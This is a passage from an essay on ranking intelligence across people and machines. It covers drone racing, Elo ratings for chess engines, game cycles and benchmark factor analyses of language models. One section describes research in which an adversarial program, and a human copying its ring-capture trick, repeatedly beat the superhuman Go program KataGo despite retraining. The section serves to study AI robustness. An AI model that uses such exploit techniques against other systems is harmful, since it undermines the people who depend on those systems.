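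Critics mostly object to what the measure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He and Andrew Pruszynski argued in a published comment that such control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of someone turning a Rubik's cube. The 10 bits include deciding which face to turn but not positioning the fingers, gripping and correcting by touch, which take a great deal of precise control.

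Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight". Jiang is less sure, because all the measurements come from behaviour, and people might form plans faster than they can carry them out. People seem able to think about only one thing at a time, which is the stronger evidence for a limit. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but nobody knows why they can't.

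The language model with 70 billion parameters writes up to 48 tokens a second, and a token is about four letters long. By the typist's formula, it therefore produces nearly 200 bits a second. That makes it about 20 times as fast as an expert typist, far less than hundreds of millions of times as fast.

### Swift against three champions

In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from their drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 kilometres an hour or more. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced Swift, a drone that flies itself, against three human champions. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift's controller had learned by trial and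 error in a simulation, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| All three | 25 | 15 |

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races aren't decisive, since a fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 25 flips 21% of the time. Its speed was more convincing. Its fastest race beat the best human time, Vanover's, by half a second, and it lost only two of its ten losing races because it was slower. In the other eight, it hit a gate or the other drone.

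Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what its sensors detected into a command, while expert pilots take an average of 220. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220. Swift could also sense its own acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel from the ground. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, a quarter as many as theirs.

Quick reactions explain only part of Swift's lead. On average, it took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots, about a quarter of the half-second by which it held the record. Much of the rest came from tighter turns. The pilots knew the track and could prepare for each turn, so a delay of 220 milliseconds mattered less than it would have if something had surprised them. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift learned in training to plan further ahead, while pilots plan only as far as the next gate.

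The pilots coped better with trouble. They could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to recover. A change in the lighting could make Swift's vision fail. Swift also didn't take its opponent into account, so it flew with just as much risk when it was well ahead, while a human in the lead could slow down to be safe.

### Later races and table tennis

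Swift raced on a track where its developers had used a motion-capture system to collect training data. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi without such help, beating three human world champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls it the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the drone had one camera, and a tiny neural network with three layers of 64 units sent commands to its motors 500 times a second.

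The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of the drone's three opponents recorded a time against it, and the drone recorded no time in the final. Bahnam and colleagues had trained several controllers, and the faster ones were less reliable. Their most reliable controller succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, which was no better than most of the human times.

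A human, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports that the institute had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds. Kim often let the drone lead and flew cleanly behind it, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. One of its developers told Dajani that recovering from a crash was the difference between Kim and the machine.

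Self-driving racing cars react faster than people, but in September 2026 they were still a few seconds slower than human drivers around a circuit (Maher, 2026, *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*).

Table tennis players have even less time. A ball hit at 20 metres a second crosses the table in about 0.14 seconds, well under a human reaction time, so players have to watch the opponent's swing and start moving before the ball leaves the bat. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player.

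Many of the results since then are for humanoid robots, which also have to keep their balance, and most are rallies rather than matches. *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (Alvy, 2025) reports that a robot called HITTER exchanged 106 shots in a row with a person. In August 2026 another humanoid played the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing, and *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (Global Times, 2026) praised the "rapid exchanges". The robots at that event relied on ten cameras around the table because they had none on board.

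The rally with Ding lasted 20 exchanges. In 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), a Beijing newspaper report, the leader of one of the competing teams says Ding was feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going. Some still went much wider than the ones it had trained on, and the robot surprised him by taking long steps to reach them. Two robots had recently kept up a 77-shot rally with each other. A long friendly rally shows good control, but not that a robot could win points against someone trying to beat it.

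### Handicaps for game-playing programs

Swift raced with its full advantage in latency, but developers have often slowed the reactions of programs that play fast video games. In 2018 OpenAI raised the reaction time of its program for the team game Dota 2 from 80 to 200 milliseconds, to stop it from winning by responding faster than any human could. The program beat the world champions the following year.

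DeepMind's AlphaStar shows why a limit on speed is hard to get right. In matches published in January 2019, it beat two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to nil. It averaged fewer actions per minute than either of them, but critics pointed out that in battles it issued short bursts of fast, accurate commands that no person could match. Professionals also make many clicks that have no effect, which inflates their averages. DeepMind therefore limited a later version to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the game through a camera, as people do. That version still ranked above 99.8% of active players.

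In a real-time computer game, limiting a program's actions forces it to win by choosing better ones, and adding a delay forces it to anticipate. These limits are meant to separate judgement from execution, but they only partly succeed because a program can still place every click precisely. The separation is also a little artificial for human players, who spend years learning to play fast and avoid plans they can't carry out in time. Chess and Go programs don't need these limits because the players take turns, though a faster computer can still examine more positions before each move.

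### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) compared reaction times with intelligence test scores in 900 people in the west of Scotland, most of them about 56 years old. The scores correlated at −0.31 with reaction time when there was one key to press, and at −0.49 when there were four. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter reaction times. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the quicker of two random people on the four-key task has about a 66% chance of also having the higher test score, compared with 60% on the one-key task.

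The link with the one-key task is more surprising because that task requires hardly any thought. It could mean that fast processing helps people reason, or that something else, such as general health, affects both. The intelligence test also had a time limit, which would favour quick people. However, in 2023 Michael Schirner and colleagues found that people with higher scores were faster on easy problems but took longer over hard ones.

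As with arithmetic, these results don't carry over to machines. A light sensor wired to a small motor could press the key within a few milliseconds, but that wouldn't suggest it was good at reasoning. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, though it can make a capable mind much more capable. A mind that worked exactly like a scientist's but ran 1,000 times as fast would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

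Such a mind could also solve problems that the scientist probably never would, without being better at any single step. Suppose each hour-long attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success. A person who makes eight attempts in a day has about an 8% chance of finding the proof. The faster mind can make 8,000 attempts in the same day, so it is almost certain to find one, provided it can recognise a correct proof. But if each attempt has no chance of success, more attempts don't help. The writer Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight.

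The speed of outside events also limits what a fast mind can do. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times as fast shortens it from 100 days to just over 10. Genewein and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts and does the same tasks at least ten times as fast. To finish this project in 10 days, it would have to speed up the experiments too, since waiting for them already takes that long.

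Which of two minds ranks higher can depend on how much time they have. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the same set of machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the humans with two hours for each problem, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, spread over several attempts. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, but a single ranking still requires somebody to choose the time limit, and that choice, like the choice of weights, can decide who comes first.

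## Chess, Go and other games

The rules of chess set the time limit and determine who wins, so nobody has to choose weights or decide what counts as a good score. This makes games the most promising place to look for a real ranking, and chess players have had one for decades.

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player whose opponent has a rating *d* points higher should average

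1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game.

| Opponent's lead in rating | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

After each game, a chess player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected score, multiplied by a constant that is normally 10 for elite players. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen of Norway led the December 2026 list with 2804, after losing almost 20 points in one event. He must therefore have scored nearly two points less than expected in that event. The next two players were 12 points behind him, so he should score 51.7% against either.

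Elo ratings give the odds between players as well as their order. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is the favourite by 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. If Ana is a 3 to 1 favourite against Ben, and Ben is a 3 to 1 favourite against Cara, then Ana should be a 9 to 1 favourite against Cara. A one-point gap therefore means the same thing anywhere on the scale, unlike a one-mark gap in arithmetic. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes no prediction.

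### Carlsen against Stockfish

The strongest widely available chess program is Stockfish, which is free. The Stockfish (2026) team released version 19 in September and measured it at up to 44 points above version 18. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a list compiled from games between programs, puts version 18 at 3612. That would make version 19 about 3656, or 852 points above Carlsen, whose expected score is

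1/(1 + 10^(852/400)) = 0.0074.

He could hope for about three draws in 200 games.

The calculation isn't reliable, though, because it subtracts ratings from two groups of players who hardly ever play each other. Stefan Pohl, who runs another list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and warns that engine chess has no human Elo numbers. Carlsen would get one point in about 570 games against an opponent with that rating. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another.

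The figure of 852 points is a guess, because only a long series of games between people and programs could measure the gap. Top players have had little reason to play one since 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program called Deep Fritz. Programs have improved enormously since then, and nobody doubts that they would win.

### How the programs got strong

Checkers was the first of these games in which a program took the world title from a human. In 1994 Chinook, a program from Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, took it from Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Tinsley withdrew from the match because of illness after six draws. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the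 start of the game until they reached those positions. A program that follows the proof can't lose, so no human or machine can rank above it by beating it.

Chess has too many possible games for a computer to check them all. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its programmers had written by hand. That speed isn't enough by itself, because a chess position has about 35 legal moves. This gives about 35⁸, or 2.3 trillion, ways to play the next four moves for each side, and Deep Blue would have taken about three hours to go through them all.

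It used a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would need to score only about 3 million of the 2.3 trillion positions, which would take 15 milliseconds. Real programs guess the order imperfectly, so they have to score more.

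In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player has around 250 legal moves each turn, and nobody had written a good formula for judging a position. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, instead learned to judge positions. One neural network, trained at first on human games, suggested moves worth considering, and another estimated who was winning. Both learned partly from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

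AlphaZero (2017) did without human games altogether. DeepMind gave it the rules and ran a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, using its neural network to guide a search.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it better predicts which moves the search preferred and who won.
3. The improved network guides the next games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against the Stockfish of the day, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics complained about the settings DeepMind had chosen for Stockfish, and in a longer match under fairer conditions the lead was about 52 points.

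The two approaches have since merged. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network too, and its developers train that network on hundreds of billions of positions scored with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's own network can pick a move without any search, by processing the position once, and it plays at a near-superhuman level this way, according to Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*.

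### How people choose a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud. Even grandmasters considered only a few moves in each position and seldom looked at more than about a hundred positions before choosing. Deep Blue went through that many in half a microsecond. The grandmasters didn't search much further than good club players, and differed from them mostly in which moves occurred to them.

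In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested where those ideas come from by showing players a position from a real game for five seconds and asking them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters seem to see familiar groups of pieces as single chunks, and the groups bring suitable moves to mind.

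This is closer to Leela's network than to Deep Blue. But human players can also say what they are trying to do, such as trading off an opponent's good bishop, and they can follow such a plan for twenty moves without calculating those moves in advance.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Elo's formula assumes that each player has a single strength, which is the same against every opponent. This assumption can fail badly in games like rock-paper-scissors. Three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively will end up with the same rating if they meet equally often. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance in every match, even though the winner is certain.

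The game of Blotto has the same problem. Each player divides soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 1-2-3 beats 3-1-2, which beats 2-3-1, which beats 1-2-3. Ana, Ben and Cara's test results follow the same pattern. In a game like StarCraft, an early attack can beat a player who spends everything on growth, growth can beat a player who spends too much on defence, and defence can beat the early attack.

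Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that circles like these are common in real games, but mostly at middling levels of skill. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of circularity, the game is shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because there are only a few ways to lose to everyone. In the middle there are many styles, each with its own weaknesses and each able to exploit another's. Near the top, a strategy must have hardly any weaknesses, so rival styles have less to exploit and the stronger player nearly always wins.

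The pattern also appears in games between people. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, grouping players by level and comparing the groups' results against one another. Circularity was greatest around the middle of the range. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) lists Hex and Connect Four among the games with this pattern, and rock-paper-scissors and Blotto among those without it. In rock-paper-scissors, no amount of practice leads to a strategy that beats all the weaker ones.

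If the spinning-top model is right, the single-scale view fits best among very strong players of games like chess. The opposite happens in mental tests and among countries in the Human Development Index, where dominance becomes rarer near the top. A chess game has a single result, so a player's strengths and weaknesses should all end up in one number, and the strongest players should have few weaknesses left.

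### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did and normally beats the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and eventually won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It won without playing Go well, and ordinary amateurs can beat it.

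A player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it can no longer save the group, and the capture usually decides the game.

People can copy the trick. One author, a Go expert but not a professional, used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo, which was examining 100,000 positions per move. He also beat Leela Zero, another program, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He beat that program again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that strong players normally give to near-beginners.

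These results form a cycle across almost the whole range of skill. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No set of ratings can describe all three results. If each possible opponent counts as a task, KataGo doesn't dominate a decent amateur, because the amateur does better against the attacking program, though worse against nearly everyone else. Czarnecki and colleagues might reply that their claim is about strategies close to perfect play, and that KataGo's evidently isn't. If so, beating every human doesn't show that a program is close to perfect play.

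Human champions may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, since nobody can practise against an unchanging copy of a champion for millions of games. But a champion who lost this way would probably not fall for it many more times, whereas retraining KataGo has been much slower. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but an updated attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more examples in February 2024, and another variant beat the version from that May. Neither repeated rounds of attack and retraining nor a different kind of neural network stopped newly trained attackers. The successful attacks mostly involved rings of stones again, in shapes that the paper describes as easy for a human to handle. Retraining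 did seem to make attacks harder to find.

### From one game to another

The chess program Stockfish can't play checkers or explain why it moved a knight. AlphaZero's method is much broader, since it also mastered Go and shogi, or Japanese chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so none of the three resulting players has the method's general ability, and the one for chess is useless at Go.

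Language models are the opposite. One model can play any game that a user describes, as well as write letters and prove theorems, but until recently most of them played chess terribly. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found only one model, o3, that did better than the average user of Chess.com, who has a rating of about 611. Bhaskar and colleagues, writing in October 2026, had several models play 32 games each against chess programs and placed them on the scale of Lichess, a free chess site:

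| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that ratings from different papers on chess-playing language models aren't comparable, because the researchers use different opponents and rating systems. The difference between 611 and 2201 therefore shouldn't be read as a year's progress. Still, a typical club player would now lose to these models, and newer ones have come out since. Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about 4% against a median grandmaster.

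It struggles to play consistently. Given 1,000 positions from human games, it chose a reasonable move in 89% of them, meaning one that lowered its chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. Small error rates add up over a game, as they do in long sums. If it did equally well on every move and the errors were independent, it would get through a 40-move game without an unreasonable move less than 1% of the time.

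Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, which joins a small language model to Leela's chess network so that it can explain its moves in English. Most of its strength came from Leela; an early version without that network lost every game. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697 after seven rounds of analysing the positions its candidate moves led to and learning from the results. It plays far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations use chess ideas less accurately, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against Sol's 3.61. Sol itself was the judge, which may have raised its own score. If being good at chess includes explaining moves, neither system ranks above the other even in this one game.

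*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and a word game. It combines the results of 147,015 matches played by 39 language models into one Elo-style rating that gives each game equal weight. The ranking changed little under six other ways of combining the games, with only about 3 or 4 in every 100 pairs of models changing places. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, and it was at or near the top in all six skills the paper considers, from planning to working out what an opponent is thinking.

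A single rating can hide large differences between models below first place. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart overall, so each should beat the other about half the time. But Opus won their matches in every pure planning game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker games. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes one strength can sum up a model's play across all ten games, an assumption that clearly fails for these two models.

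### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun (2026), use chess to argue that human intelligence is less general than people think. They claim that Magnus Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and only seems good because other humans are so bad at it. The best programs are far stronger than he is, and it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

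A ranking of human players doesn't show how much better it is possible to play. In 1990, someone who looked only at people's ratings could have supposed that Kasparov was close to perfect at chess. Programs have since overtaken him and then each other, which shows that neither he nor the earlier programs were close to perfect.

Carlsen is still good at chess, even though Stockfish is better. "Good", like "tall", normally depends on a comparison, and a man of two metres is tall even though a giraffe of that height would be short. Even compared with all players, human and machine, Carlsen does very well. *LLM CHESS* gives his Chess.com rating as 2839, which is more than 2,200 points above the site's average user. Stockfish's lead over him is about 850 points on one list and 1,100 on another. Gaps that large are well outside the range in which anyone has tested Elo's formula, but on these figures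 he is at least twice as far above an ordinary player as Stockfish is above him.

A standard that doesn't depend on other players would have to be perfect play. Perfect play is known for checkers, where Tinsley came remarkably close to it, and for chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, where tables list the correct result. These tables make it possible to count how often a player turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Nobody knows the correct result for the rest of chess, though most experts believe the full game is a draw. If so, many drawn games between grandmasters may contain no decisive mistake. Carlsen could then be quite close to perfect on most moves and still lose to Stockfish nearly every time, because one mistake can lose a game.

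The ease of writing a stronger program isn't good evidence against him either, because today's programmers can start from the almost half a century of work between Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess and Deep Blue. That ease does show that playing chess well, like multiplication, takes less computation than people once assumed.

Programs also need far more practice than people. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaZero played 400 times that many in training. The person could also learn from books and other people's games, though, which AlphaZero never saw.

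## Language models and their uneven abilities

A language model can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words. Researchers can therefore give many models the same set of tests, as Spearman did with schoolchildren, and look for a positive manifold, in which those that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. They can't do this with a chess program, because it only plays chess.

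### Models as test-takers

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The correlation between tests averaged 0.73, and a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of about 0.6. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence", because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

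Three studies from 2026 found even stronger factors. Krakauer used 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover school and university subjects, primary-school maths problems, competition maths, short programming exercises and graduate-level science questions. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The data set had 421 entries, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Those 96 entries represent 89 models, because some models appear more than once with different settings for how much they reason.

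| Study | Published | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | March 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | April 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | August 2026 | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The percentages aren't fully comparable. Krakauer's and Zhu's are for the first principal component, while Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis, which tends to give a lower share of the variance. Using fewer tests also raises the share a little. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.75, the first component accounts for 80% of the variance with five tests and 77% with 12. But these differences are small, and all four studies found a factor at least as strong as the one usually found among people.

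Researchers agree less about how many other factors there are. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60. Zhu notes that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding when a leftover pattern is more than noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from another leaderboard. The structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted the answers they had held back. This is fairly close to the compromise psychologists reached for human abilities.

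Even a factor this strong doesn't put all models in one order. In Zhu's data, the benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. If all 12 correlated at that level and the scores followed a normal distribution, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on every benchmark about 42% of the time. That is more than twice the 18% for people on ten tests, so the single-scale view fits language models better than it fits people. But in more than half of the pairs, each model would beat the other on at least one benchmark. This would be even more common among models with similar overall scores, which are the ones people most often need to choose between.

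### Epoch AI's capability number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank on a programming benchmark, for instance, predicts its rank on a maths benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another maths benchmark does.

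Epoch AI uses this agreement to give each model a single capability score. Developers usually drop a benchmark once it becomes too easy, so old and new models often have few tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked them through models and benchmarks that overlap. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they assumed that

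score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is much like Elo's formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score 17% and GPT-5 93%. For its published index, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

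The formula assumes the single-scale view, so the model with the higher capability gets the higher predicted score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues know that this isn't true of real models and chose the assumption for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in the real scores on average.

Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a benchmark of real programming problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second component after this profile of strong programming and weak vision and maths. A developer choosing a model to write software would have missed useful information by looking only at the main number.

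The number also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight, as splitting the arithmetic test did in the calculator example. A specialised model can score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component's share in each, using four of the five benchmarks:

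| Period | Models | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that until early 2024 all the leading developers trained bigger networks on more text, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialise, for instance by training models to reason at length, use tools or write code.

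The last figure is almost worthless because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor with so few models. When he instead added models one by one to a single group, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

Benchmarks that have become too easy could also explain some of the fall. When most new models score above 90% on a test, the differences between their scores are small and depend more on luck and mistakes in the answer key. The test's correlations with other tests then drop, even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

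The larger studies don't support a fall to 64%. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75%, and Zhu found 79% on a leaderboard from July 2026, almost two years after Krakauer's last period began. The smaller drop from 92% to 80% may be real, and Krakauer found a similar one, from 92% to 77%, on all five benchmarks. But that comparison has only seven models in each period. The larger studies can't show whether the drop is real because neither ran the same tests on separate groups of older and newer models. That would require many models from each period and tests that are still hard for all of them.

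Krakauer also claims that, apart from the general factor, models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he subtracted that factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But this kind of subtraction automatically produces negative correlations. If a teacher records each mark as points above or below the student's own average, the student's high marks have to cancel out the low ones. With five equally weighted tests, the correlations have to average about −0.25, whatever the students are like.

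Two pairs of tasks were exceptions. Competition maths still correlated at 0.59 with graduate-level science, and primary-school maths at 0.53 with short programming exercises. So models that were unusually good at one task in a pair tended to be unusually good at the other, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

### What pushes the scores together

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Different abilities can correlate across language models for a similar reason, since newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI writes that "models separated by years differ on almost any task."

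In Krakauer's data, a model's release date accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on primary-school maths and 72% on graduate-level science. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. Removing the effect of release date from all five benchmarks lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%.

Zhu made the same adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

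Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at 19 kinds of reasoning task, such as following the positions of shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he controlled for the number of parameters. If all the correlations were equal, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 66% to 51%, and 51% is within the usual range for people.

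Whether to remove the effect of time depends on the question. Newer models are more capable, so someone asking whether GPT-5 ranks above GPT-2 has no reason to remove it. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month has a reason to, because the trend over time doesn't distinguish them.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of the web will probably do better on both history and biology questions, even if the two abilities share no mechanism. Ilić and Gignac's word "achievement" fits this possibility well, because a well-read student would also do better in many subjects.

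Hardy and colleagues also point out that a large part of their leaderboard consists of modified versions of a few original models. The 4,000 entries therefore contain much less information than 4,000 separately trained models would, and the results lean towards whichever original models have the most modified versions.

Developers also train their models to do well on the benchmarks their customers look at. If one company spends twice as much as another on preparing for each of ten benchmarks, its model will probably lead on all ten, even if the ten skills are unrelated. People who take intelligence tests have seldom practised for all of them, so preparation matters less for *g*.

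A correlation that comes from preparation is still real, but it may not extend to tasks that nobody prepared for. Zhu tested whether a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on four others, which imitate paid professional work or require several steps with tools. The average of a model's other 11 scores accounted for 77% of the variation in these four, only slightly less than the 81% that three factors together accounted for. With some other prediction methods, which fitted worse, the average did better than the three factors. But these four benchmarks were also on a public leaderboard, so developers could have prepared for them too. A better test would use private tasks that developers had never seen.

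### Why people don't fall on the same line

Even a perfect factor among models wouldn't show where people belong. Suppose three models and one person take two tests, with these invented marks:

| | Science questions | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 10 |
| Middling model | 50 | 40 |
| Strong model | 80 | 70 |
| Person | 30 | 95 |

The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variation among them. We can work out a model's score on one test from its score on the other by adding or subtracting 10. The person doesn't fit this rule, because she scores close to the weak model on science and above the strong one on puzzles.

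We could still give her a single number, her average of 62.5, which is between the middling model's 45 and the strong model's 75. But a model with that average would get 67.5 on the science questions and 57.5 on the puzzles, which is very different from her scores. We can work out a model's score on each test from its average, but we can't do that for her.

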